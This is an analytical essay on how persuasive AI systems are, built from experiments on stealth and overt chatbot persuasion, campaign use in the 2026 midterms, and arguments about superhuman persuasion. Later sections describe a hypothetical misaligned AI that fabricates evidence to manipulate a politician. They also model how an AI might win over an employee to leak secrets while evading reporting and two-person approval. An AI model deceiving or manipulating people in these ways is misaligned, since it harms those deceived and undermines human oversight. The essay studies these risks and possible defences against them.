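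In this example, the effect stops growing even though nothing limits how far the person can be persuaded. More frequent conversations would raise the level at which it stops, because less of the effect would fade between them. If the person had a ceiling of 15 points, the second conversation would raise the effect from 5.2 points to 15 instead of 18.2, and talking every week would keep it close to 15 but never above it. Researchers could therefore tell fading from a ceiling by varying the time between conversations and checking whether the highest level changes.

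The assumption that every conversation adds 13 points is probably too generous. An AI is likely to use many of its best arguments the first time, and the person may tire of the subject. Unless they cause a backlash, later conversations would at worst restore the original effect without adding to it. That could still help a campaign, which could hold one conversation early to find out what a voter cares about and another just before the election.

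Hardly any evidence exists on which of these would happen, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as an open question. Many of their participants had several conversations, but within each experiment every conversation was about a different issue. The corrections in the experiments on conspiracy theories don't settle the question, because the second AI argued against the first instead of adding to its case.

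In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect of repeated stealth persuasion built up over eight weeks. But the chatbot made only brief remarks in conversations about other things, so this result is a poor guide to what eight full conversations would do. The team had also planned a survey four weeks after the experiment, which would have shown how long the much larger effect of a single overt conversation lasted. They cancelled it because the effect of the stealth persuasion was so small.

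Repetition matters more when there is a longer delay between the conversation and the action. If a chatbot can show a petition, a donation form or a "buy" button at the end of a conversation, the effect needs to last only a minute. If a campaign talks with a voter in spring about an autumn election, about a seventh of the effect would remain by polling day, assuming it fades at the rate found in the 2026 follow-up.

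## Whether people have the conversations in which AI persuades

Nearly every effect described so far was measured in people whom researchers recruited to talk with an AI about a particular subject. Outside a study, a campaign or a chatbot company has to get that conversation started. In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, in which a person receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. In their 2025 framework for judging the political risk from chatbots, Chen and colleagues point out that AI experiments almost always measure only the second step.

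If people rarely have the conversations in which AI persuades, AI could be very persuasive in experiments and still have little influence elsewhere. The best evidence on this comes from the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, run in the summer of 2026. It compared stealth persuasion, where a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about other things, with overt persuasion, where the whole conversation is about the position the chatbot is arguing for.

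### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The researchers built their own chatbot app and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use it. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid participants. For four weeks, participants got used to the app by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. People who already used another chatbot could import its notes about their preferences.

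The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary version.
- 632 people used the ordinary version and then, during the final survey, had one overt conversation in which a chatbot argued against their view of UBI.

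Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The stealth version could bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject was already something like jobs, money or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people, since few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday subjects.

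| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three questions on UBI | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% intervals, and the second row counts neutral people as opponents. One conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

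The comparison somewhat favors the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many of the stealth remarks were weeks old by the final survey. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's effect on British political issues, about 0.14 SD would be left after a month, which is still four times the stealth effect.

### Why stealth persuasion did so little

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to the app's daily digest and put suggested conversations about the economy on its home page. Even then, only 60% of the group had encountered UBI by the end, and it came up in just 3.4% of the group's conversations.

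Missing exposure explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect occurred among the 60% who encountered UBI, the average effect on those people was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 SD. Velez and colleagues divide by 0.51 instead, because the stealth instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. This gives 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the overt effect. Missing exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five is a difference between people who received the overt messages and people who received the stealth ones.

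The obvious explanation is that each mention of UBI was brief. A passing remark can't develop an argument or answer an objection, and people have forgotten it by the time the next one comes. This probably matters more than the total amount of text, which was similar. The sentences about UBI came to 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one, but people who encountered UBI at all did so in nearly four conversations on average, for a total of roughly 200 words over the eight weeks. Not all of the stealth text argued the assigned side, however.

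There is some evidence of forgetting. The estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.09 SD among those with an opening in the seven days before it. These people were not a random group, so the figures are only suggestive, and even the higher one is just two-fifths of the overt effect.

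Additional remarks didn't seem to change opinions more either. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

Hidden persuasion can work fairly well when the person is already discussing the relevant subject. In the pilot, where the researchers paid people to discuss social media, a chatbot with similar hidden instructions had an immediate effect of 0.17 SD, five times that of the main experiment. Secrecy therefore doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the small effect in the main experiment.

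People in the stealth group also rated the app as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did (by 0.12 and 0.13 SD), and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not clearly send fewer messages during the experiment, but unlike ordinary customers, they were paid to use the app.

A determined company might do better than this, because the researchers deliberately kept the instructions mild and didn't train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content. But on most political issues, a company would have even fewer chances to persuade people. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the app and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

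### The price of a conversation

A campaign that can't wait for chances to talk to people can pay them to talk to an AI. Chen and colleagues tried to work out what this would cost per persuaded voter, compared with ordinary advertising. They started from their experiment on college tuition for unauthorised immigrants, in which an AI and a video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards. The effect of each was about 5 points a month later.

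People in an experiment have to watch the video, so it would have less effect as a real advertisement. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals to estimate the effect of a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median estimate was 14% of the effect in the experiment, but the estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. The calculation uses the lowest estimate, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one voter in 2,000. At $50 per thousand views, persuading one voter would cost $100.

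For the AI, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to chat with a bot, and counted how many did. They also worked out the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
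| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

AI's apparent cost advantage depends on treating the chatbots and the video unequally. The calculation cuts the video's effect by 99% and doesn't reduce the AI's at all, even though it counts anyone who typed a single message as having had a full conversation. With the experts' median of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than any of the chatbots. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who has come to support a tuition policy, and votes for candidates are harder to change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect and understated the video's.

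The response rate is more informative than the prices. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) sent the bot at least two messages. With a lasting effect of 5 points per conversation, that averages 0.04 points for each person who saw the advertisement, almost the same as the 0.05 points assumed for the video. On these assumptions, a conversation is 100 times as persuasive as the video, but only about one in a hundred people who see the advertisement have one, which cancels the advantage.

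Prolific avoids this problem by paying people who have already agreed to take part in studies, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. A campaign that talked with every one of them would gain about 5,500 supporters.

### Reach against persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, a co-author of the 2025 study of 19 models, generalizes this kind of arithmetic in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. A message's influence on a population is its effect per person multiplied by the number of people it reaches. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more influence than a highly persuasive message with a typical audience.

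The second half of this argument fits political advertising well, but AI conversation could be an exception, since it was ten times as effective as the alternative in the UBI experiment. However, people have to agree to a conversation, whereas an advertisement reaches them while they are doing something else, so the most persuasive format also tends to reach the fewest people.

An illustrative calculation shows how the factors combine. Suppose that AI raises support for a policy by 13 percentage points among the people who talk with it, that 5% of the population does so, and that 15% of the effect is left when they vote:

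13 × 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 0.1 percentage points

That is one person in a thousand. The first figure is close to what Chen and colleagues measured, and the last is close to what remained in the longest follow-up of AI conversations about policy. The 5% is a guess, and it is high for a campaign that has to invite strangers, given a response rate of 0.9%.

| Change to the example | Effect on the population |
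|---|---|
| None | 0.1 points |
| The AI is twice as persuasive | 0.2 points |
| The AI persuades every opponent it talks with (half the population) | 0.4 points |
| None of the effect fades | 0.65 points |
| Everyone talks with the AI | 2 points |

In the third row, half of the people who talk with the AI already support the policy, so the AI can raise support among them by at most 50 points. Even a perfect persuader would therefore have less influence on the population than the original AI would if everyone talked with it. An election forecast depends more on how many people have the conversation than on whether persuasion has a psychological ceiling. The ceiling matters more when the concern is what an AI could do to one particular person, such as an official with access to a secure system, because the persuader then needs only one conversation.

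The calculation also doesn't account for how the three factors depend on each other. People who accept an invitation to discuss politics may already follow it closely, and Velez and colleagues note that such people's attitudes are usually the hardest to change.

### More content for the same audience

AI can also write huge numbers of articles and posts, which requires no conversation. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Velez and colleagues think this will change public opinion less than many people fear. They expect most people to keep reading little political news, and lasting changes in opinion to remain hard to produce at scale. They expect larger effects from AI helping groups with few resources to produce content and monitor people, and from governments that control AI development, which could build their own account of events into the models.

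A real propaganda campaign supports the "easy to produce" half of this view. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, a Russian operation used AI to publish many more articles on more topics, and readers in a study found these articles as persuasive as the earlier ones and the website as credible as before. But researchers showed the articles to those readers, and publishing more articles does not necessarily bring more readers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* points out that false information has no effect unless people see it, and that people have limited time and attention.

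Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, written before the 2024 American election, gives a reason why volume might matter anyway. Most false stories reach only a handful of people, but a few spread widely, so publishing more stories raises the chance that one will take off. If one story in 10,000 does, a propagandist who publishes 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one success. But everybody else can publish more too. If all publishers produce ten times as much and people read no more than before, the average story's chance of taking off falls to a tenth, and a propagandist gains only by expanding faster than the rest.

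### The 2026 midterm elections

After the 2024 elections, *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, concluded that generative AI had influenced those elections less than people claimed, partly because the intended audience was hard to reach. The American midterms in November 2026 were a better test, because the models were much more persuasive and some campaigns used them to hold conversations with voters.

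CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how campaigns give an AI agent approved material and instructions for talking with voters by text message. The agent records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds, and it can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia, was one of the candidates who used such agents, though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI".

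Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that 1.7% of the voters contacted in one campaign responded to the chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. So only about two or three of every thousand voters contacted had a long exchange. The response rate comes from a single campaign, but it is close to the 0.9% who chatted after seeing the Meta advertisement.

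Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The election results are weak evidence about how well AI persuades, because they are consistent both with AI persuading people powerfully in very few conversations and with it not persuading them at all. Viewers can't argue with an AI-generated advertisement any more than with an ordinary one. Many other things move votes and cause polling errors, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Even the text conversations could not have produced a visible swing. If a campaign had texted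 every voter, and each of the 1.7% who replied had become 13 points more likely to support its candidate, its share of the vote would have risen by 0.2 points, a twentieth of the polling error.

The same is true of the foreign influence operations that Tadepalli describes. OpenAI's first report on the subject covered five, and none rose above the second of six levels on a scale of how widely an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. The operations failed to attract an audience, so nobody can tell from these cases what would have happened if they had.

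### Voters who start the conversation themselves

Campaigns have trouble starting conversations about politics, but some voters start them on their own. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT, far longer than any conversation in the persuasion experiments.

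Political conversations are a small share of what people do with chatbots. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues in a broad sense, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, the user asked whom or what to vote for. At the September rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections about once every 20 weeks.

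The share of conversations about politics rises as an election approaches. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* estimates that the May 2026 primaries in eight states raised the share of conversations there that were mainly about politics by around 20%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September.

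All these figures measure conversations, not people. A user who asks ChatGPT to debug code all day and asks about the election once adds very little to the political share, but has still received political information from an AI. The proportion of voters who consulted a chatbot is therefore probably much higher than 0.51%, but these data don't show how much higher.

Most of these people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Anthropic reports that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races, ballot measures and other contests with little publicity. Campaign research suggests that persuasion also works best in such contests. Someone who asks on Election Day may vote within hours, before the effect fades. With no fading, the illustrative calculation gives 0.65 points instead of 0.1, which could decide a close local race.

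However, a chatbot asked about an election does not necessarily try to persuade the user. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, and NPR reports that OpenAI monitors its models for political bias. But McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that some chatbots got facts about voting wrong and recommended candidates. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, so a systematic shift in one direction would need a consistent bias in the model or its sources, or a company that chose to create one.

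If a company did choose to, it would avoid the main problem the stealth chatbot had with UBI, because voters' own questions would already be on the right subject. Velez and colleagues think outside researchers could catch this by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and checking whether the answers had become more political. Such audits should detect a bias that appears in everyone's answers. They would have more trouble detecting a chatbot that argues against each user's own view, as the one in the experiment did, unless the auditors posed as users with different opinions.

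### Ways to get more exposure

A company could also have its chatbot argue openly with all its users, but this would annoy them. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, which was conspicuous enough that newspapers reported it.

To estimate how users might react to open argument, Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led the stealth chatbot to mention UBI and generated an overt reply to each. A separate AI that predicts which replies people will like scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply brought up UBI. This suggests that people who had asked about something else would dislike open argument, although it is a model's prediction rather than a measurement of customers leaving.

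Commercial pressure would protect people much less in a country whose government decides which chatbots they can use, because they might have no alternative to switch to. This is one reason to take Nyhan and colleagues' concern about state control seriously.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, could have long conversations with their users and also gain their trust. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form one-sided emotional bonds with them. The UBI experiment gives this idea only slight support. The stealth effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the app beforehand and 0.021 SD among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants only planned trips with the app for four weeks, so the experiment is a poor test of how persuasive a companion could be after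 someone has confided in it for a year.

A companion would still have to turn the conversation to politics. At the rate in the UBI experiment, someone who had ten conversations a day would hear about the subject two or three times a week, and a passing remark might have no more effect in a friendly chat than it did in the app. The danger seems greater if the user enjoys talking with the companion about anything, because the companion can then hold a full conversation on the subject.

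### Effects too small or too early to see

The lack of visible effects so far may also reflect slow adoption. Campaigns were still experimenting with AI text conversations in 2026, and most AI spending went to advertisements. Reply rates could rise as people get used to talking with machines, or fall as they receive more and more campaign messages.

Measuring small effects is a more lasting problem. To detect an effect of 0.1 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, a simple randomised experiment would need about four million people in each group. Researchers can reduce that number by adjusting for people's prior views, but it would still be far larger than in any study of AI persuasion so far. The UBI experiment, with 2,566 people, could not distinguish a 1-point effect from zero. Yet in an electorate of 100 million, 0.1 points is 100,000 people, and some elections are decided by smaller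 margins.

Small effects could also add up. In *The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023), Cunningham argues that a single advertisement is a tiny part of all the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime. Experiments can therefore find small effects even if media exposure almost completely determines people's political views. The same could be true of chatbots that people consult for decades on every subject. The UBI experiment can't test this idea, because the average person in the stealth group heard about UBI in only two conversations.

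## The argument that AI will exceed any limit seen in experiments

Some researchers expect AI to become far more persuasive than any experiment has shown. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that AI can significantly exceed the best human persuaders, is reasonably likely to do so soon, and could use this ability to take power from humans.

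The argument combines four claims, which other writers also make. First, some people have had enormous influence over others. Second, different persuaders succeed with different people, so a system with all of those persuaders' skills would surpass each of them. Third, persuasion involves much more than argument. It also works through trust, long relationships, incentives and changing what people think others believe. Fourth, experiments that use short chats with strangers measure almost none of this.

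### What would count as superhuman

Linch sorts persuasive ability into rough tiers.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| Median human | An ordinary person |
| Median professional, at their own job | Salespeople, marketers, diplomats |
| Peak human | Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak on several important dimensions |

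Some writers add higher levels, such as an AI that makes people do things they would never normally do by means nobody understands, or one that controls the body directly with words or sounds. These are doubtful because hypnosis seems to work mainly on willing people, and there is no sign of a phrase that works on the brain as a software exploit works on a computer. But Linch's definition requires neither, so these doubts don't count against the possibility of an AI that is a much better politician than Clinton.

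Linch defines persuasion as "directed manipulation and social influence". This includes lies, selective truths, flattery, and changes to a person's emotions or sense of identity. It excludes crude threats and bribes, so a robot threatening someone with a gun doesn't count. An experiment in which people rate a policy from 0 to 100 tests only a small part of what this definition includes.

In October, Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, placed current AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median human and the median professional, because its effects outside experiments seemed small. In December, Linch gave separate estimates, placing AI between professionals and the most persuasive people in experiments, and between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. The real-world estimate is lower partly because sales, marketing and similar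 industries have adopted language models no faster than other office work, while software engineers have adopted them very quickly.

### Famous persuaders and forgotten failures

Proponents argue that if people like Lenin, Rasputin and the cult leader Charles Manson could win deep devotion, a more capable AI could too.

However, we pick these people out after they have succeeded. Suppose 10,000 equally persuasive people each try to found a movement, and each has a one in a thousand chance of meeting the right followers at the right time. About ten will succeed, and their biographers will probably credit their charisma. A leader who succeeded repeatedly in different countries or circumstances would be better evidence of skill, but most famous leaders rose to power only once or twice.

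Rasputin and Manson also owed much of their influence to circumstances, so their cases don't show how far either man could have persuaded a randomly chosen stranger. Rasputin's hold on the Russian imperial couple depended on their belief that he could help their sick son, and other people at court disliked him enough to murder him. Manson used drugs as well as words, and his followers had chosen to join him.

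Proponents reply that an AI doesn't need to rely on one leader's luck. It could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who fail and concentrate on those who make progress. In the example above, backing 3,000 of the would-be founders would give a 95% chance of at least one success. This is a fair reply, but the AI would succeed by making many attempts, not by being more persuasive than the people it backs. It would also need the money and access to support thousands of people without anyone noticing.

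Chatbots may create some of the right circumstances themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts published in February 2026, says that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users. Some users have become strongly dependent on a chatbot, developed delusions or killed themselves after long conversations, although investigations were continuing. If the conversations caused this, AI can already have an extreme effect on a few people, which a ten-minute experiment would almost certainly miss.

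But as far as anyone knows, no one chose those outcomes in advance. A persuader has to get a particular person to do a particular thing, which is much harder than having unpredictable effects on a few people among millions.

### Combining every persuader's skills

Most people resist most persuaders, but perhaps nearly everyone would give in to someone. Suppose there are ten kinds of persuader, and each can win over 10% of the population. If each wins over a different tenth, a system with all ten sets of skills could persuade everybody. If they all win over the same tenth, the system could persuade only that tenth. If each persuader's success with a person is independent of the others', the system could persuade about 65% of the population (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

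So the strength of the argument depends on how much these groups overlap. The persuasion experiments can't measure that, because each person normally heard only one persuader on an issue. The limited indirect evidence suggests considerable overlap. In Costello's experiments on conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, whichever side it took. In other studies, tailoring arguments with basic personal information has added very little to their persuasiveness.

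Those studies tailored the argument, though, and changing who makes it might matter more. A veteran may listen to another veteran because of their shared experience. An AI has no such past but can invent one online. Linch describes a covert experiment by researchers in Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. They ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds.

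That is impressive, but about one user in 50 still ranked ahead of the AI, and the forum's members have said they are open to persuasion. False identities are also harder to maintain with people who meet in person or can check them.

The combined persuader also needs a good way to find out which approach works on each person before it makes a mistake. If each of the ten approaches works on a different tenth of people and the AI chooses at random, it will persuade 10% of them, no more than a single human would. It could try the approaches one after another, but a person who has caught it pretending to be a veteran is unlikely to believe it when it claims to be a doctor.

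### Trust earned over years

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to dismiss a loyal adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI suggests that the adviser is disloyal. A think tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by the chief of staff all support the claim, but the AI has influenced or invented much of this evidence. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find.

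An AI could get past people's defences by building a record of accuracy, which is a different method from the one tested in chat experiments. If an adviser has been right about 99 of its last 100 surprising claims, a sensible person will tend to believe the next one. Epistemic vigilance, the set of checks people use to decide whom to believe, would lead them to trust the AI.

The essay answers three objections:

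- Governments may adopt AI slowly, leaving it few officials to persuade. The reply is that adoption is already quick, and that the US Defense Department announced in January 2026 that it would put leading models on its networks.
- People resist beliefs that go against their interests. The reply is that officials who trust a very capable AI will do better than those who don't, so their interests will favour believing it.
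- Other people or other AIs may expose the lie. The reply is that the AI may choose what the official sees, and that a rival AI would have to be both willing and in a position to speak up.

The last reply is the most important. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a second AI reversed the first one's effect on average, but only because the researchers had arranged for every participant to talk with it. An official who gets all their information through one system lacks that protection. An organisation could protect the official by giving a rival system access to the same evidence, and the essay recommends something similar.

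The story depends on strong assumptions. The AI outperforms people at all work that can be done remotely, it wants to deceive them, and copies of it may cooperate. The essay presents this as a pessimistic case. It doesn't claim that this AI could persuade people that 1 + 1 = 3, but it argues that an AI probably wouldn't need that much power over people to reach its goals. Officials in this scenario would already be following the AI's advice on most things, so the danger would come as much from that delegation as from the AI's skill at persuasion.

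An AI also risks losing people's trust when it uses that trust to deceive them. One lie among a thousand claims is hard to find with random checks. But an AI trying to gain power would want to lie about important matters, such as whom to fire, and people are more likely to check those.

### Deals, evidence and expectations

An AI might also persuade people without deceiving them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show them that it really is in their interest. An AI could be better than any human at finding actions that benefit both that person and whoever is using the AI. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower limit on how persuasive AI could be, and expects even this limit to be well above human ability.

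An AI could plausibly gain influence in business by finding useful deals, since many probably go unnoticed. This is less relevant to whether it could change firm beliefs or get people to do something that harms them. The danger would come from deals that benefit both parties but harm someone else, such as a deal in which an official profits from weakening a safety rule. Rival AIs could offer the same person better deals, which would reduce any one system's influence.

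Selecting evidence is another method on Linch's list, and economists have worked out its limits in a simple case. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. The judge thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts only if the probability reaches 50%, so without further evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor can choose what investigation to carry out but must report the result honestly.

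The best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 such defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, and the judge convicts in all 60 cases. The judge understands exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly, yet convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

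No prosecutor could do better, however skilled, because the judge's beliefs have to average out to the original 30%. The maximum conviction rate is the starting probability divided by the probability the judge requires to convict, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. A judge who required 90% would convict at most a third of the time. This limit applies only to listeners who know how the persuader chose the evidence. Someone who thought the investigation was impartial could be persuaded beyond it.

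Finally, a persuader can change what people expect others to do. Suppose ten generals would each join a coup if they expected at least five of the others to join. If an AI convinces all ten that the others will join, they all will, even though none has changed their mind about the government. Experiments on individual attitudes can't detect this influence. It requires the generals to learn about each other mainly through the AI, since a few private conversations could reveal that nobody had yet agreed to join.

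### What short experiments leave out

Proponents are right that experiments cover little of this. Linch adds that experiments may underestimate the models even on the task they test. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/ChangeMyView, the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers, compared with the 98th for the accounts in the Zurich experiment. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations. But the contractors rated how good an argument seemed, while the Zurich researchers counted how often real users changed their minds. The gap therefore reflects both the different measures and the fact that the Zurich accounts could invent a life story.

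Missing evidence doesn't support either side. Over a long relationship, AI might become much more persuasive, or people might get better at recognising its mistakes and habits.

Training an AI to persuade people through relationships would be slow. The reward model in the 2025 study learned from conversations of about nine minutes each. If each example were a six-month relationship, a large company could run them all at once but would still wait six months for the results. Ten rounds of improvement would take five years. Many of the outcomes that matter most, such as an official leaking a secret, are too rare or too dangerous to use for training.

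A company could look for earlier signs of success, such as whether people come back, follow advice or buy something. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on users' feedback may already reward manipulation by accident, and notes that companies are starting to use AI sales agents. Sales provide quick, plentiful feedback, so this approach would probably make AI much better at selling before it made AI better at recruiting spies.

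AI might also get better at persuasion without practising it directly, if general intelligence helps it understand people. A sceptic can answer that evolution has shaped human minds for persuasion far more than for mathematics, so humans may be closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. AI's lead over champion debaters at persuading people by text weakens this answer, although most of that lead came from writing faster.

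After new evidence in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch became somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could fully automate that research. If automated researchers come first, they could work on persuasion, but they would still have to wait for people to respond.

### One insider or a whole electorate

How much a limit on persuasion matters depends on the persuader's goal. An AI that moves everybody by 1 point on a 100-point scale has the same average effect as one that moves one person in 100 by 100 points and the rest not at all. The two are about equally useful for shifting public opinion, but if the persuader needs one employee to open a secure system, only the second might work.

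If an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of 300 employees, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it persuades none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that it persuades at least one is about 95%. With a 0.1% chance per person, the chance that it persuades at least one is still about 26%.

Some proponents conclude that an AI needs to be only slightly more persuasive than humans, because it can hold many conversations at once and coordinate the people it wins over. A small group with different skills who trusted each other through the AI could achieve more than its members could separately. But a scheme that needs several people is harder to carry out than one that needs a single person. If an AI has an independent 1% chance of winning over each of 300 employees, its chance of winning over at least five is about 18%.

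The independence assumption is doubtful, because the AI would use the same abilities on everyone. Suppose its method has a 50% chance of persuading 2% of people and a 50% chance of persuading none. The average is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 300 gives in falls from 95% to about 50%. If the method has only a 10% chance of working at all, trying it on more people can never raise the chance of success above 10%.

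Differences between employees have the opposite effect. If three of the 300 would certainly give in and the rest never would, the average is again 1%, but success is certain. An AI that could identify those three in advance, perhaps from their debts or grievances, would need to approach only them.

Some employees will also report a suspicious approach. The table assumes that the AI approaches people one at a time, that each has a 1% chance of giving in, and that the first report ends the attempt.

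| Chance that each person reports the approach | Chance that someone gives in first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

Even a fairly low reporting rate therefore helps a lot. The AI could avoid this by approaching all 300 people at once. If 5% reported it, that would be about 15 people, but perhaps too late to stop someone from copying a file. Proponents would also point out that an assistant people already use can influence them gradually during ordinary work, without making a suspicious approach. In that case, the organisation would have to look for signs of manipulation in the assistant's records.

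Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action helps much less if the AI can choose the pair. If each of 300 employees has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance that at least two give in is 80%. If the organisation divides them into 150 fixed pairs and both members of a pair have to agree, the chance that any pair approves the action falls to 1.5%.

All these results depend on the 1% figure, which is invented. No one has run an experiment to measure how many people an AI could persuade to betray an employer, and a small one wouldn't be reassuring. If researchers tested 1,000 people and none gave in, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success among 300 people is 59%.

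### How official and company assessments treat the uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether persuasion has a ceiling. It says the risks could rise steeply as developers train models further and people come to depend on them, or level off because of practical obstacles, such as the cost of reaching people and their exposure to competing views. The report is already out of date on one point, because it compares AI in conversation mainly with non-experts, and AI beat expert persuaders four months later.

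Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. One is the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". A model meets Google's threshold for this ability only if its manipulation is also reasonably likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

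The threshold does not require a model to be more persuasive than humans, so one only as good as a skilled con artist might meet it by talking with millions of people. But Google classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, where a person uses the model to cause harm, while Linch mainly fears an AI that manipulates people for its own ends. The framework has a separate heading for models that might undermine human control, which covers their ability to evade oversight and doesn't mention persuasion.

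Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the current edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+*. It raised the recommended security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, to protect them better against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Google argues against more costly measures, saying that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. That argument is reasonable for propaganda, which opponents can answer, but less so when a model manipulates a single employee into giving away a secret in an afternoon.

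Google DeepMind (2026) tests manipulation with randomised experiments on people's attitudes and behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model released that autumn, includes independent external testing and an assessment of harmful manipulation. Tests that compare averages are a sensible way to assess the risk to public opinion, but they could easily miss a model that has almost no effect on most people and an extreme effect on a few.

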